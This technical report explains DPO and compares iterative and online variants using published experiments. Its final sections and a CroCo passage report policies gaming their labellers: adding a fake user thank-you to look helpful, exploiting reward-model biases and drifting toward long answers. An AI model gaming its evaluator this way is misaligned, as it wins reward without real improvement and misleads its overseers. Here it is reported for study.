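# Iterative and online DPO as settings for comparing data-generation strategies

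## What DPO does and how iterative and online DPO differ

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The original method, offline DPO, uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training starts. In later versions, the language model produces new responses for comparison during training. Iterative DPO generates a large batch of responses each round, while online DPO generates a small batch at every training step. Researchers use both methods to study which responses are worth comparing when each comparison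 requires money or computing time.

DPO is no longer the strongest method available. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition November 2026) puts reinforcement learning slightly ahead of it. Lambert reports that developers of leading models still use DPO widely because it is simple and lets them try out changes to the training data quickly. That also makes it convenient for experiments on data.

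### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes a response to a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The notation π(y | x) means the probability that the policy π writes response y when given prompt x.

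Preference training usually starts after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to prompts. DPO uses a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, π_ref, and measures how far the policy has moved from it.

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which is better. The labeller can be a person, a reward model or another language model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one method in which a language model labels two new responses at each training iteration.

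### From preferences to a loss

DPO takes over from RLHF an assumption about where the labels come from. Every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to every response's reward does not change these probabilities.

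Training should then raise the average reward without letting the policy wander too far from the reference model. The regularised objective J expresses both demands:

J(π) = average reward of π's responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the policy itself generates. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

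The policy that maximises J has an exact formula:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into J gives, for a single prompt, J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ maximizes J.

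For a real language model the formula is useless as it stands, because Z is a sum over every possible response. The trick of DPO is to run it backwards:

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. Z cancels. What remains is an expression for the probability of a label in terms of the ideal policy and the reference model alone. Putting the trainable policy in the ideal one's place and maximising the likelihood of the observed labels gives the DPO loss for a pair in which y_w won and y_l lost:

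loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward. It is high for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model, so the policy doubles as a reward model and the update doesn't require a separate one. A training step on a pair raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a larger weight when the implicit reward is higher for the loser. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

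### A case with two responses

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The formula multiplies 0.5 by e for A and by 1 for B, which gives 1.359 and 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 1.859, gives the ideal policy's probabilities, 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B.

| Policy (A / B) | Average reward | KL in nats | J |
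|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ideal: 0.731 / 0.269 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Always A: 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The policy that always answers A earns the most reward but has the lowest J of the three, because its last gains in reward add a lot of divergence. This ranking depends on β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the ideal policy answers A with probability above 99.99%.

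DPO finds the ideal policy in this example without being given a reward. If the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 73.1% of its comparisons with B, and the average loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by exactly 1. This happens when the policy gives A probability 0.731 and B probability 0.269. The implicit rewards are then 0.38 and −0.62, each 0.62 below the true reward.

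This result depends on the labeller's randomness. If the labeller always picks the response with the higher reward, A wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and training pushes towards the "always A" policy, which has a J of 0.31. A simulated labeller that samples its choice using reward-based probabilities is therefore a different experimental set-up from one that always picks the higher score, even when both use the same reward model.

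### Why the choice of responses matters at all

With unlimited labels, DPO ends at the same policy in this example regardless of how often the generator (the model, or combination of models, that produces the responses) produces A or B, as long as it sometimes produces both. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the Bradley-Terry model the ideal solution can be independent of the sampling rule for certain objectives, but calls this independence fragile. If it held in practice, a clever data-generation strategy would offer little benefit beyond speed.

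Learning speed matters because labels are limited. A pair of identical responses produces no update, because the two halves of the update cancel. Two independent draws from the reference policy above differ half the time, while two draws from the ideal policy differ only 39% of the time. Long responses are rarely identical word for word, but if a policy usually answers in one way, many of the labels can still go to near-duplicates.

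A bigger difficulty is that the loss depends only on the two responses in each pair. Suppose a third response, C, never appears in the data, and the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. If A beats B and training moves the policy to 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, the loss on that pair drops from 0.69 to 0.22 (with β = 1), even though A has become less likely and three quarters of the probability is now on a response that nobody has judged. Lambert describes this pattern, called preference displacement, as a known weakness of DPO whose practical impact is uncertain, and as a possible reason why methods with fresh data do better. A generator that samples from the updated policy would produce C most of the time, so the labeller could judge it.

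The Bradley-Terry model may also be wrong. It implies that preferences are transitive, but *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that human preferences are not, particularly when the labels pool many people's judgements. It also notes that reward models of this type are only about 70% accurate. If preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the order DPO learns depends on which response the generator produces most. If it produces mostly B, the informative comparisons are A against B and B against C, and DPO learns the order A, B, C. If it produces mostly C, DPO learns the order B, C, A from the same labeller.

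Similar problems can occur without circular preferences. Chen and colleagues studied identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO with a different loss. They proved that for some transitive preferences, the sampling rule alone can put the best response in any rank except the last.

All of this stems from a mismatch between the DPO loss, which measures how well the policy explains the labels, and J, which measures how good the policy is. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, note that DPO has no theoretical guarantee about how much a lower loss raises the expected reward. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, try to close the same gap by changing which responses the labeller sees.

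### One loop for both settings

Feng and colleagues write iterative and online DPO as a single procedure. Stripped of their own sampling rule, it runs as follows:

1. Draw n prompts from the prompt set.
2. Generate two responses to each.
3. Ask the labeller which of the two is better.
4. Train the policy on the n labelled pairs with the DPO loss, then return to step 1.

The two settings differ in the value of n. In iterative DPO, n is the size of the whole prompt set, and each pass through the four steps is a round. In online DPO, n is the size of one training batch, and each pass is a single update of the policy.

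In practice, iterative and online DPO differ in how out of date the responses become. Online DPO uses responses from the current policy for every update, whereas iterative DPO does so only for the first update of each round. Feng and colleagues, for example, used a dataset with 161,000 training prompts. At a batch size of 64, the default in the original DPO experiments, one round over such a set takes about 2,500 updates, so the last update uses responses from a policy about 2,500 updates old.

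Intermediate values of n are common. *MaPPO* (2025), which presents a variant of DPO, describes an iterative pipeline that splits the prompt set into equal parts and uses one per round. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the whole range by the synchronisation interval s, the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. With one pass over each new set of pairs, s is n divided by the batch size. Online DPO has s = 1 and offline DPO has s = ∞. They call DPO with values in between, such as 5, 10 and 100, semi-online.

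Large rounds suit human labelling because a team can work through one large batch at its own pace. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, consider it practically infeasible to go back to human annotators at every training step. Using a reward model as the labeller removes that obstacle, but the trainer must still generate new responses for every update.

In a clean comparison, the data-generation strategy changes only step 2. The simplest strategy draws both responses independently from the current policy. Another draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model. A third, best-of-N pairing, generates several responses and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

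To attribute a difference in results to the data-generation strategy, an experimenter has to keep the rest of the loop the same: the starting policy, prompts, labeller, reference model, β, loss, and number of updates. Feng and colleagues, for instance, trained Llama-3.1-8B with one reward model as the labeller throughout, a fixed reference model, and β = 0.1, and started the competing runs in each setting from the same policy.

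A fair comparison also has to control the amount of labelling. In earlier work, best-of-N pairing with eight responses had the labeller score all eight, whereas a plain strategy has it label only two. If best-of-N does better, the reason may be that it gets four times as much information from the labeller. Feng and colleagues therefore used the policy's own implicit reward to pick the top and bottom candidates and showed the labeller only those two. This equalises the labelling, but best-of-N still generates eight responses against two. Another of their baselines, which pairs a response from the policy with one from the reference model, came with a modified DPO loss, so its results combine the effects of the strategy and the loss.

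After the first update, the competing runs have different policies, and each strategy then draws on the policy it helped produce. Early advantages and early mistakes can both compound. These experiments compare whole training runs, so the strategy that looks best over a run may not supply the most informative pair at every point in it.

### Online and on-policy

Training is online if new data arrive while it is under way, and data are on-policy if they come from the policy being updated on them. Xu and colleagues treat on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. Iterative DPO is online in this broad sense because every round brings new data, but after the first update of a round the data are no longer on-policy, since they come from an older policy.

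DPO allows this because its loss can be computed on any pair, regardless of where the responses came from. Lanchantin and colleagues contrast it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that they ran only on samples from the current policy because its behaviour on older samples lacks a clear theoretical basis. DPO can therefore be used with unusual data-generation strategies, such as pairing a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. Such a pair is fresh but only half on-policy, even when the loop generates new pairs at every step.

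Authors disagree on how stale "on-policy" data can be. Zhao and colleagues classify responses replayed from earlier policies as off-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. Lambert reports an even looser usage around Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe, where a dataset prepared in advance counted as "on-policy" if some of its responses came from the model being trained and the rest from other models.

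Papers use the word "online" even less consistently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "online DPO" only when fresh pairs are generated at every step. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) applies "online" to data that the current policy regenerates after every T updates, without fixing T. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) groups work on both kinds of loop under "online iterative DPO", and Ye and colleagues use "online iterative" in their title. Readers should check the number of updates between generations before comparing a claim that online DPO beats offline DPO with any other result.

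In this report, online DPO means generating responses at every training step, and iterative DPO means generating them once per round, even if the original paper used a different name. Responses are "on-policy" only if they are sampled from the policy being updated on them.

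## Iterative DPO in practice: the RLHF Workflow experiments

Iterative DPO took its repeated cycle of labelling and training from earlier work with human labellers. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta's Llama 2 team in 2023 trained their chat models in roughly weekly cycles. In each cycle, crowdworkers compared responses from the latest model, and the developers then trained on the new comparisons. Both companies used reinforcement learning for the training step. In December 2023, two research groups used DPO for that step instead.

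One of them, also at Meta, was mainly interested in a different loss. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced "Iterative DPO" to compare with their own method. They first ran DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs. The resulting model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a new pair. They then ran a second round of DPO on the old and new pairs together. The win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 50.2% to 53.6%, compared with 54.7% for their own loss.

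The other group, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), came to the loop from theory. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, they took the regularised objective J as the goal and asked which two policies should write the responses in each pair. In their main algorithm, one response comes from the best policy that the data so far support. The other comes from a policy that differs from the first where the reward estimates are least certain, while staying close to it in KL divergence. They proved that this finds a near-optimal policy in a limited number of rounds if the reward is a linear function of known features. Nobody can calculate the required uncertainty exactly for a large neural network, so practical versions use stand-ins, such as an earlier checkpoint or the best of several samples. The proof motivates these versions but doesn't strictly cover them.

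Four of the same researchers then helped turn the idea into a public recipe, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published as *RLHF Workflow*.

### One round from start to finish

Before the first round, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on public instruction data to get the starting policy, and kept a frozen copy as the reference model for the whole run. They also trained a reward model on about 850,000 comparisons from ten public datasets, because they could not afford human labellers.

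Each round uses 20,000 prompts, a third of a pool of 60,000 that includes general chat, mathematics and coding. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, or 320,000 in total. (The paper contradicts this elsewhere by describing the choice as best-of-8.) For variety, the policy samples half of the responses at a temperature of 1.0, which follows the model's own probabilities, and half at 0.7, which favours more likely tokens. Anthropic had obtained variety by comparing models from different points in training, and the Llama 2 team by adjusting the temperature.

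The reward model scores every response. For each prompt, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become the preference pair, and the other 14 are discarded. If the two are identical, the prompt yields no pair. This best-of-N pairing requires 320,000 scores to produce at most 20,000 pairs, which is practical for a reward model but not for human labellers.

The team had also trained a model that compares two responses directly, and it was better at judging reasoning than the reward model (94.7% accuracy against 86.4%). They still chose the reward model because ranking 16 responses takes only 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Scores also made it easy to subtract a penalty for length.

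Picking the best of N samples keeps the effective generator fairly close to the original policy. The KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 1.8 for N = 16. The two responses in a pair can therefore differ considerably in quality while both remain plausible outputs of the current policy.

Dong and colleagues then train the policy with DPO, using β = 0.1, batches of 128 pairs and two passes over the data. The reference model stays fixed, but each round continues training the policy from the previous round. Earlier versions of the loop restarted from the initial model each round and trained on all the pairs collected so far. Over three rounds, that means training on 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 in total, compared with 60,000 when each round uses only the new pairs. Dong and colleagues report that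 continuing from the previous policy with only new pairs halved the training time, which is consistent with these totals, and that they saw no loss of performance.

The updated policy then writes responses to the next 20,000 prompts. After three rounds, the recipe keeps whichever policy does best on a validation set.

### The benchmark results

The main tests use GPT-4 as a judge. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge, a preview version of GPT-4, prefers the model's answers to its own on 805 prompts, and corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 prompts from real users, without the length correction. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10. The last three rows cover school mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

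| Benchmark | Starting model | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 |
| GSM8K (%) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| MMLU (%) | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| HumanEval (%) | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO on all three chat benchmarks. It also beat Meta's Llama-3-8B chat model, which scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Knowledge and programming scores barely changed.

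The 8.8-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't isolate the value of fresh responses, because the prompts, the labeller and the amount of training differed as well as the responses. The offline model trained on Nectar, a different public dataset, for one pass instead of two.

The labeller alone could account for a gap of this size. When Dong and colleagues reran the loop with another public reward model, UltraRM-13B, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 31.3% to 20.7%, below the offline baseline. UltraRM has a stronger bias towards long answers, and the policy wrote longer ones. Adding a length penalty to the original reward model made answers about 40% shorter and raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.1%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. Changing the judge's configuration also raised the main model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.3% to 37.2%, with no change to the model itself. The experiment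 is good evidence that the recipe produces a strong chat model, but it is close to useless for measuring what the rounds contribute.

### Where the gain comes from

Xiong and colleagues had run a fairer comparison a few months earlier, in which both methods received the same number of labels. They used a 3-billion-parameter model, with UltraRM-13B in place of a human labeller. Offline DPO received 77,000 labelled pairs at the start. The iterative run received 25,000 at the start and 52,000 more over three rounds. Each new pair contained one response from the current policy and one from the starting model. On UltraRM's scale, the starting model scored 0.27, offline DPO 2.15 and iterative DPO 2.67.

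RLHF Workflow also plots average reward against KL divergence from the reference model for checkpoints in each round. At the same divergence, each round's checkpoints earned more reward than the previous round's. Longer responses explain at most part of this improvement. The average length grew from 161 tokens in the first round to 263 in the third, but offline DPO's responses already averaged 241.

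A third run in the same experiment trained a separate reward model on the original 77,000 pairs, then used that model to choose and label new responses in several stages. The run scored 2.59, so most of the advantage over offline DPO was available without new labels from UltraRM, the simulated human.

This is odd, because a reward model trained on a dataset can't contain more information about preferences than the dataset does. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried to explain it in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They gave offline and iterative DPO the same labelled pairs and the same 2.8-billion-parameter starting model. For iterative DPO, they also fitted a reward model to those pairs and used it to label the policy's own responses over three rounds. They evaluated the results with a separate "gold" reward model, which had supplied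 the original labels.

Offline DPO gained 1.22 in reward over the starting model. Iterative DPO gained 0.16 after one round, 1.20 after two and 1.71 after three, so it surpassed offline DPO only after the third round. It also took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO.

Zhang and colleagues credit part of the advantage to the separate reward model, which judged responses better than the DPO policy's implicit reward did. The implicit reward depends on the policy's probabilities for thousands of possible tokens, whereas a reward model adds a small layer that outputs one number. That restriction seems to help. When the team flipped labels at random, only the policy could memorise them.

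To use this advantage without generating new responses, they trained offline DPO on the original pairs with the reward model's probabilities as additional labels, which raised the reward gain from 1.22 to 1.39. This closes only about a third of the gap to iterative DPO on this measure, although they call the results comparable. The rest of the gap presumably comes from fresh responses, from pairing the best with the worst, or from both, but their experiment doesn't separate these effects.

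Relying on a learned labeller also makes iterative DPO vulnerable to very noisy labels. With 30% of the original labels flipped, it still beat offline DPO, 0.82 to 0.66. With 45% flipped, offline DPO gained 0.14, while the iterative policy ended 1.50 below its starting point. At that noise level, the reward model had learned little of use, and iterative DPO trained on its mistakes in every round.

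### What rounds do to the data

In RLHF Workflow, each round makes two passes over 20,000 pairs in batches of 128, which takes about 310 updates. By the end of a round, the model is therefore about 310 updates past the version that generated the new responses.

A labeller's preference for A over B still holds at the end of a round, but the pair becomes less representative of the policy, which starts to give answers the labeller hasn't seen. The policy also learns less from old pairs, because the DPO update gives a pair a weight of 0.5 when the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses are equal, but only 0.05 once the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 3. Reusing pairs from earlier rounds, as Xu, Lee and colleagues did, makes the training data older still.

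Refreshing the generator more often would keep the pairs closer to the current policy, but refreshing it less often has practical advantages. Software built for fast generation works best on large batches, and a trainer can finish generating text and free the memory before updating the model. Standard reinforcement learning with PPO, by contrast, keeps four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that estimates future reward.

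Developers can also collect human labels between rounds, even on a large scale. The Llama 2 team added about 1.4 million new comparisons to 1.5 million existing ones. Developers can retrain the reward model or change the sampling temperature between rounds too, and researchers working on mathematics have done both.

### Correct answers in place of a reward model

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the labeller can be a simple check of the final answer. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applied iterative DPO to reasoning in this way, pairing solutions that reach the right answer with solutions that don't. Such a check isn't biased towards long answers, but it accepts correct results reached through faulty reasoning.

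In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how far the approach could go, starting with a single round in which Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight solutions to each training problem. Training on random pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution raised the model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 63.0%. Selecting the pairs with trained reward models gave between 62.2% and 64.0%, so checking only for correctness lost very little accuracy.

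In another experiment, they updated both the policy and the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. After each round, another language model marked the policy's latest solutions, and they trained the reward model on those marks. Average accuracy rose from 62.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, and the reward model became better at finding wrong steps.

For their main result, Tu and colleagues went back to the correctness check and ran six rounds on 8,000 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Performance had almost levelled off after three rounds at a temperature of 0.7, so they raised the temperature to 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the last to get more varied solutions. The loop supplies less data as the policy improves, because a problem yields a pair only if the policy gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. With eight attempts, a policy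 that solves a problem half the time produces a usable pair in 99% of cases, but this falls to 57% at a 90% success rate and to 8% at a 99% success rate.

The final model averaged 48.2% on five benchmarks, up from 32.0% for the model it started from. SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, two reinforcement learning projects that started from the same model and also trained on 8,000 problems, averaged 48.8% and 47.7%. Tu and colleagues conclude that iterative DPO can match reinforcement learning, which slightly overstates the evidence. Two of the five benchmarks are competitions with only 30 and 40 questions, and one question on the smaller one moves the average by about 0.7 points, more than the gap to either project. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, iterative DPO scored 74.8%, against 77.2% and 79.8% for the two reinforcement learning projects.

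The saving in compute is much clearer. Each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of generation and one hour of training on four A800 GPUs, and the whole run took about a day. SimpleRL-Zero used 32 faster H100 GPUs for a day and a half, and PURE-VR used eight A100s for a day.

The method's results also depend heavily on the starting model. In the single-round tests, Llama-3.1-8B went from 25.4% to 25.7% with the correctness check, and to 26.5% with the best reward-model selection. Tu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 already tended to check and revise its work, which DPO could strengthen, and that Llama did not. The Qwen model's solutions do contain phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate" before any DPO training. The researchers did not test the explanation directly by first training Llama to check its work, although they cite research in which training on long worked solutions made self-improvement possible.

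## Online DPO in practice: feedback from a language model at every step

Online DPO needs a labeller that can give feedback during every training step. People are too slow for this, which leaves reward models and language models. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* and called the method online AI feedback (OAIF). Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular open-source training library, now presents OAIF as the library's online DPO method. Users of the library can also supply their own labeller.

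Guo and colleagues avoided reward models because these are usually trained once, on responses from older models, and their judgements may get worse as the policy starts to write differently. A general-purpose language model that follows written instructions doesn't depend on that dataset.

### One training step

Each step begins with 128 prompts. The current policy generates two responses to each at a temperature of 0.9. The labeller then receives a description of a good response, the prompt and the two responses, with an instruction to output "1" or "2". The probabilities it assigns to those two tokens serve as its preference.

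Language models tend to favour a response because of its position, so the labeller scores each pair in both orders and OAIF averages the results. If the labeller gives response A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, the average is 0.55, so A is narrowly preferred. If it gives 0.6 to whichever response comes first, both responses average 0.5 and neither is preferred.

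The DPO loss receives only a winner and a loser, so a 0.55 preference counts as much as a 0.99 one. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, object to discarding the strength of the preference. When they asked language models to score each response separately, the scores also matched human choices more often than direct comparisons did. For Qwen2-72B judging summaries, agreement was 75.0% with scores and 71.4% with comparisons.

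The update itself involves a shortcut. In offline DPO, the policy's parameters affect only the loss. In online DPO, they also affect which responses the policy samples, so the full gradient of the average loss ℓ has two parts:

∇ E[ℓ] = E[∇ℓ] + E[ℓ × ∇ log(π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x))]

OAIF keeps only the first part and treats the responses and labels as fixed data. Guo and colleagues present this as a practical choice, but the second part would be unhelpful anyway. It would lower the loss by making the policy less likely to sample pairs that it ranks wrongly, without necessarily making its responses better. Omitting it changes nothing at the first step, because the policy still equals the reference model, so every pair has a loss of log 2 and the second part averages to zero.

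### Results against offline DPO

The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, after supervised fine-tuning. The labeller was the much larger PaLM 2-L. Guo and colleagues tested three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), giving helpful replies, and giving harmless replies, the last two in conversations collected by Anthropic. Offline DPO trained on the human-labelled pairs in the datasets for these tasks, while online DPO used only the prompts from those datasets. Both used β = 0.1.

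The team used another Google model, Gemini Pro, for automatic evaluation to reduce the risk of rewarding a policy for matching the preferences of the model that labelled its training data. Gemini Pro agreed with human preferences about 70% of the time.

On TL;DR, both methods soon beat the starting model on most prompts. Around step 3,500, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. By then it had processed 448,000 pairs from a fixed dataset, at 128 pairs per step. Online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps.

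The human evaluation compared the best checkpoint from each run, so the late collapse of offline DPO doesn't explain these results:

| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Quality out of 5 (online / offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 / 3.57 |

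The second decimal place suggests more precision than the evaluation probably had. The TL;DR percentages exactly match 58, 26 and 7 out of 91, so the raters may have compared as few as 91 pairs of summaries. Even with so few pairs, 58 wins to 7 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Raters also compared four TL;DR models at once. They chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the other 26% were ties. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on a language model's labels. Online versions of two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC, also beat their offline versions by wide margins, so the advantage isn't specific to the DPO loss.

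### Fresh responses or a better labeller?

In Guo and colleagues' main comparison, offline DPO learned from human labels on other models' responses, while online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's labels on responses from the model being trained. Because both the responses and the labeller changed, the comparison can't establish their conclusion that offline, off-policy data hold these methods back.

Their own experiment with smaller labellers shows how much this matters. The policy still generated new responses at every step, and only the labeller changed. The table gives online DPO's win rates on TL;DR, as judged by Gemini Pro:

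| Labeller | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

With the two smaller labellers, online DPO lost to offline DPO, so fresh responses weren't enough to beat human labels on old ones. Human raters saw a smaller difference for the smallest labeller, giving online DPO 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46.

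Guo and colleagues found further evidence for this when they ran online DPO with RLAIF's reward model as the labeller. This version beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the version that used PaLM 2-L directly. Both versions had equally fresh responses, so the large gap must come from the labels.

One result is more favourable to freshness. With the somewhat larger PaLM 2-S as the policy and PaLM 2-XS as the labeller, online DPO won 59.4% of helpfulness comparisons against offline DPO, which used human labels. The labeller's strength alone does not easily explain this result, since the labeller was smaller than the policy. PaLM 2-XS may still judge helpfulness better than it judges summaries, or the human labels for helpfulness may be noisier.

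The obvious missing experiment is offline DPO on the same old pairs, relabelled by PaLM 2-L. If that closed most of the gap with online DPO, the change of labeller would explain most of the improvement. A further run could train on one large batch of responses from the starting model, also labelled by PaLM 2-L. This would separate the benefit of training on the policy's own responses from the benefit of refreshing them. Lanchantin and colleagues later varied only the refresh rate.

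He and colleagues repeated the main comparison with open models, using Qwen2-7B as the policy and Qwen2-72B as the labeller. GPT-4 Turbo judged each trained model against the starting model. Online DPO had a higher win rate than offline DPO on TL;DR (78.5% vs. 67.2%), helpfulness (89.8% vs. 81.3%) and harmlessness (83.6% vs. 77.9%). The offline run again used human labels, so the repetition confirms that online sampling and model labels work in combination, but it has the same confound. Their discussion overlooks one exception, which is that online IPO scored 79.7% on helpfulness, slightly below offline DPO.

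### The same labeller, online and offline

A few experiments have kept the labeller the same, and their results conflict.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small labeller, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 30% of a human-labelled dataset. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-3B with a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs on which the labeller is confident. On Anthropic's conversations, a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's 61.3% of the time with offline pairs and 55.1% with online pairs. On TL;DR, the figures were 56.6% and 46.2%, so by this measure online training made the model slightly worse.

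Afzali and colleagues blame a mismatch between the labeller's training data and the new responses. The labeller was trained on pairs from the old dataset, and the policy's responses fell in a different region on a map of the texts' embeddings (numerical summaries of their content). When they replaced the labeller with an existing reward model, also based on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain online DPO reached 85.3% and 66.9%. A small labeller can therefore work well online. The results come from single runs, but differences of 20 points or more are hard to attribute to chance.

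*CroCo* (2026) also found online DPO worse when both methods used the same reward model. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and held that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and fluctuated more. The paper's explanation is that online training lets the policy find and exploit the reward model's biases. That is plausible, but poor tuning of the online run could equally explain the lack of improvement. Rising reward alongside falling quality would be much better evidence of exploitation.

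*D2PO* (2024) reports the opposite result. Methods that collected preferences during training did much better than offline methods with the same total number of labels. The number of policy updates could differ between them, so this comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. D2PO also uses the new labels to keep retraining a reward model, which then labels further pairs cheaply. On the Word Collector task, this approach reached a reward of about 35 with 100 expensive labels, while a method that used only expensive labels needed 300.

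These findings are consistent with each other if fresh responses help only when the labeller can judge them. Offline pairs are easy to label for a labeller trained on similar ones. In online training, the policy's responses keep changing, and a labeller that doesn't generalise to the new responses mislabels them. PaLM 2-L apparently generalised well enough, and D2PO retrains its reward model to keep it accurate on new responses. These experiments don't show how good a labeller has to be, and the answer probably varies by task.

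### What the policy learns from its labeller

Online training also gives the policy many chances to learn which responses its labeller prefers. In early helpfulness runs by Guo and colleagues, the policy began adding an imaginary user reply thanking it for being so helpful. Guo and colleagues stopped this by instructing the labeller to treat such additions as unhelpful.

OAIF's responses became significantly longer, which complicates the comparison because both people and language models often prefer long answers. Guo and colleagues addressed this by sorting the TL;DR summaries into six groups by length and comparing the human scores within each. Online DPO's summaries scored higher than the other methods' at a given length, so length is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. However, the groups need not contain summaries of the same posts, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.

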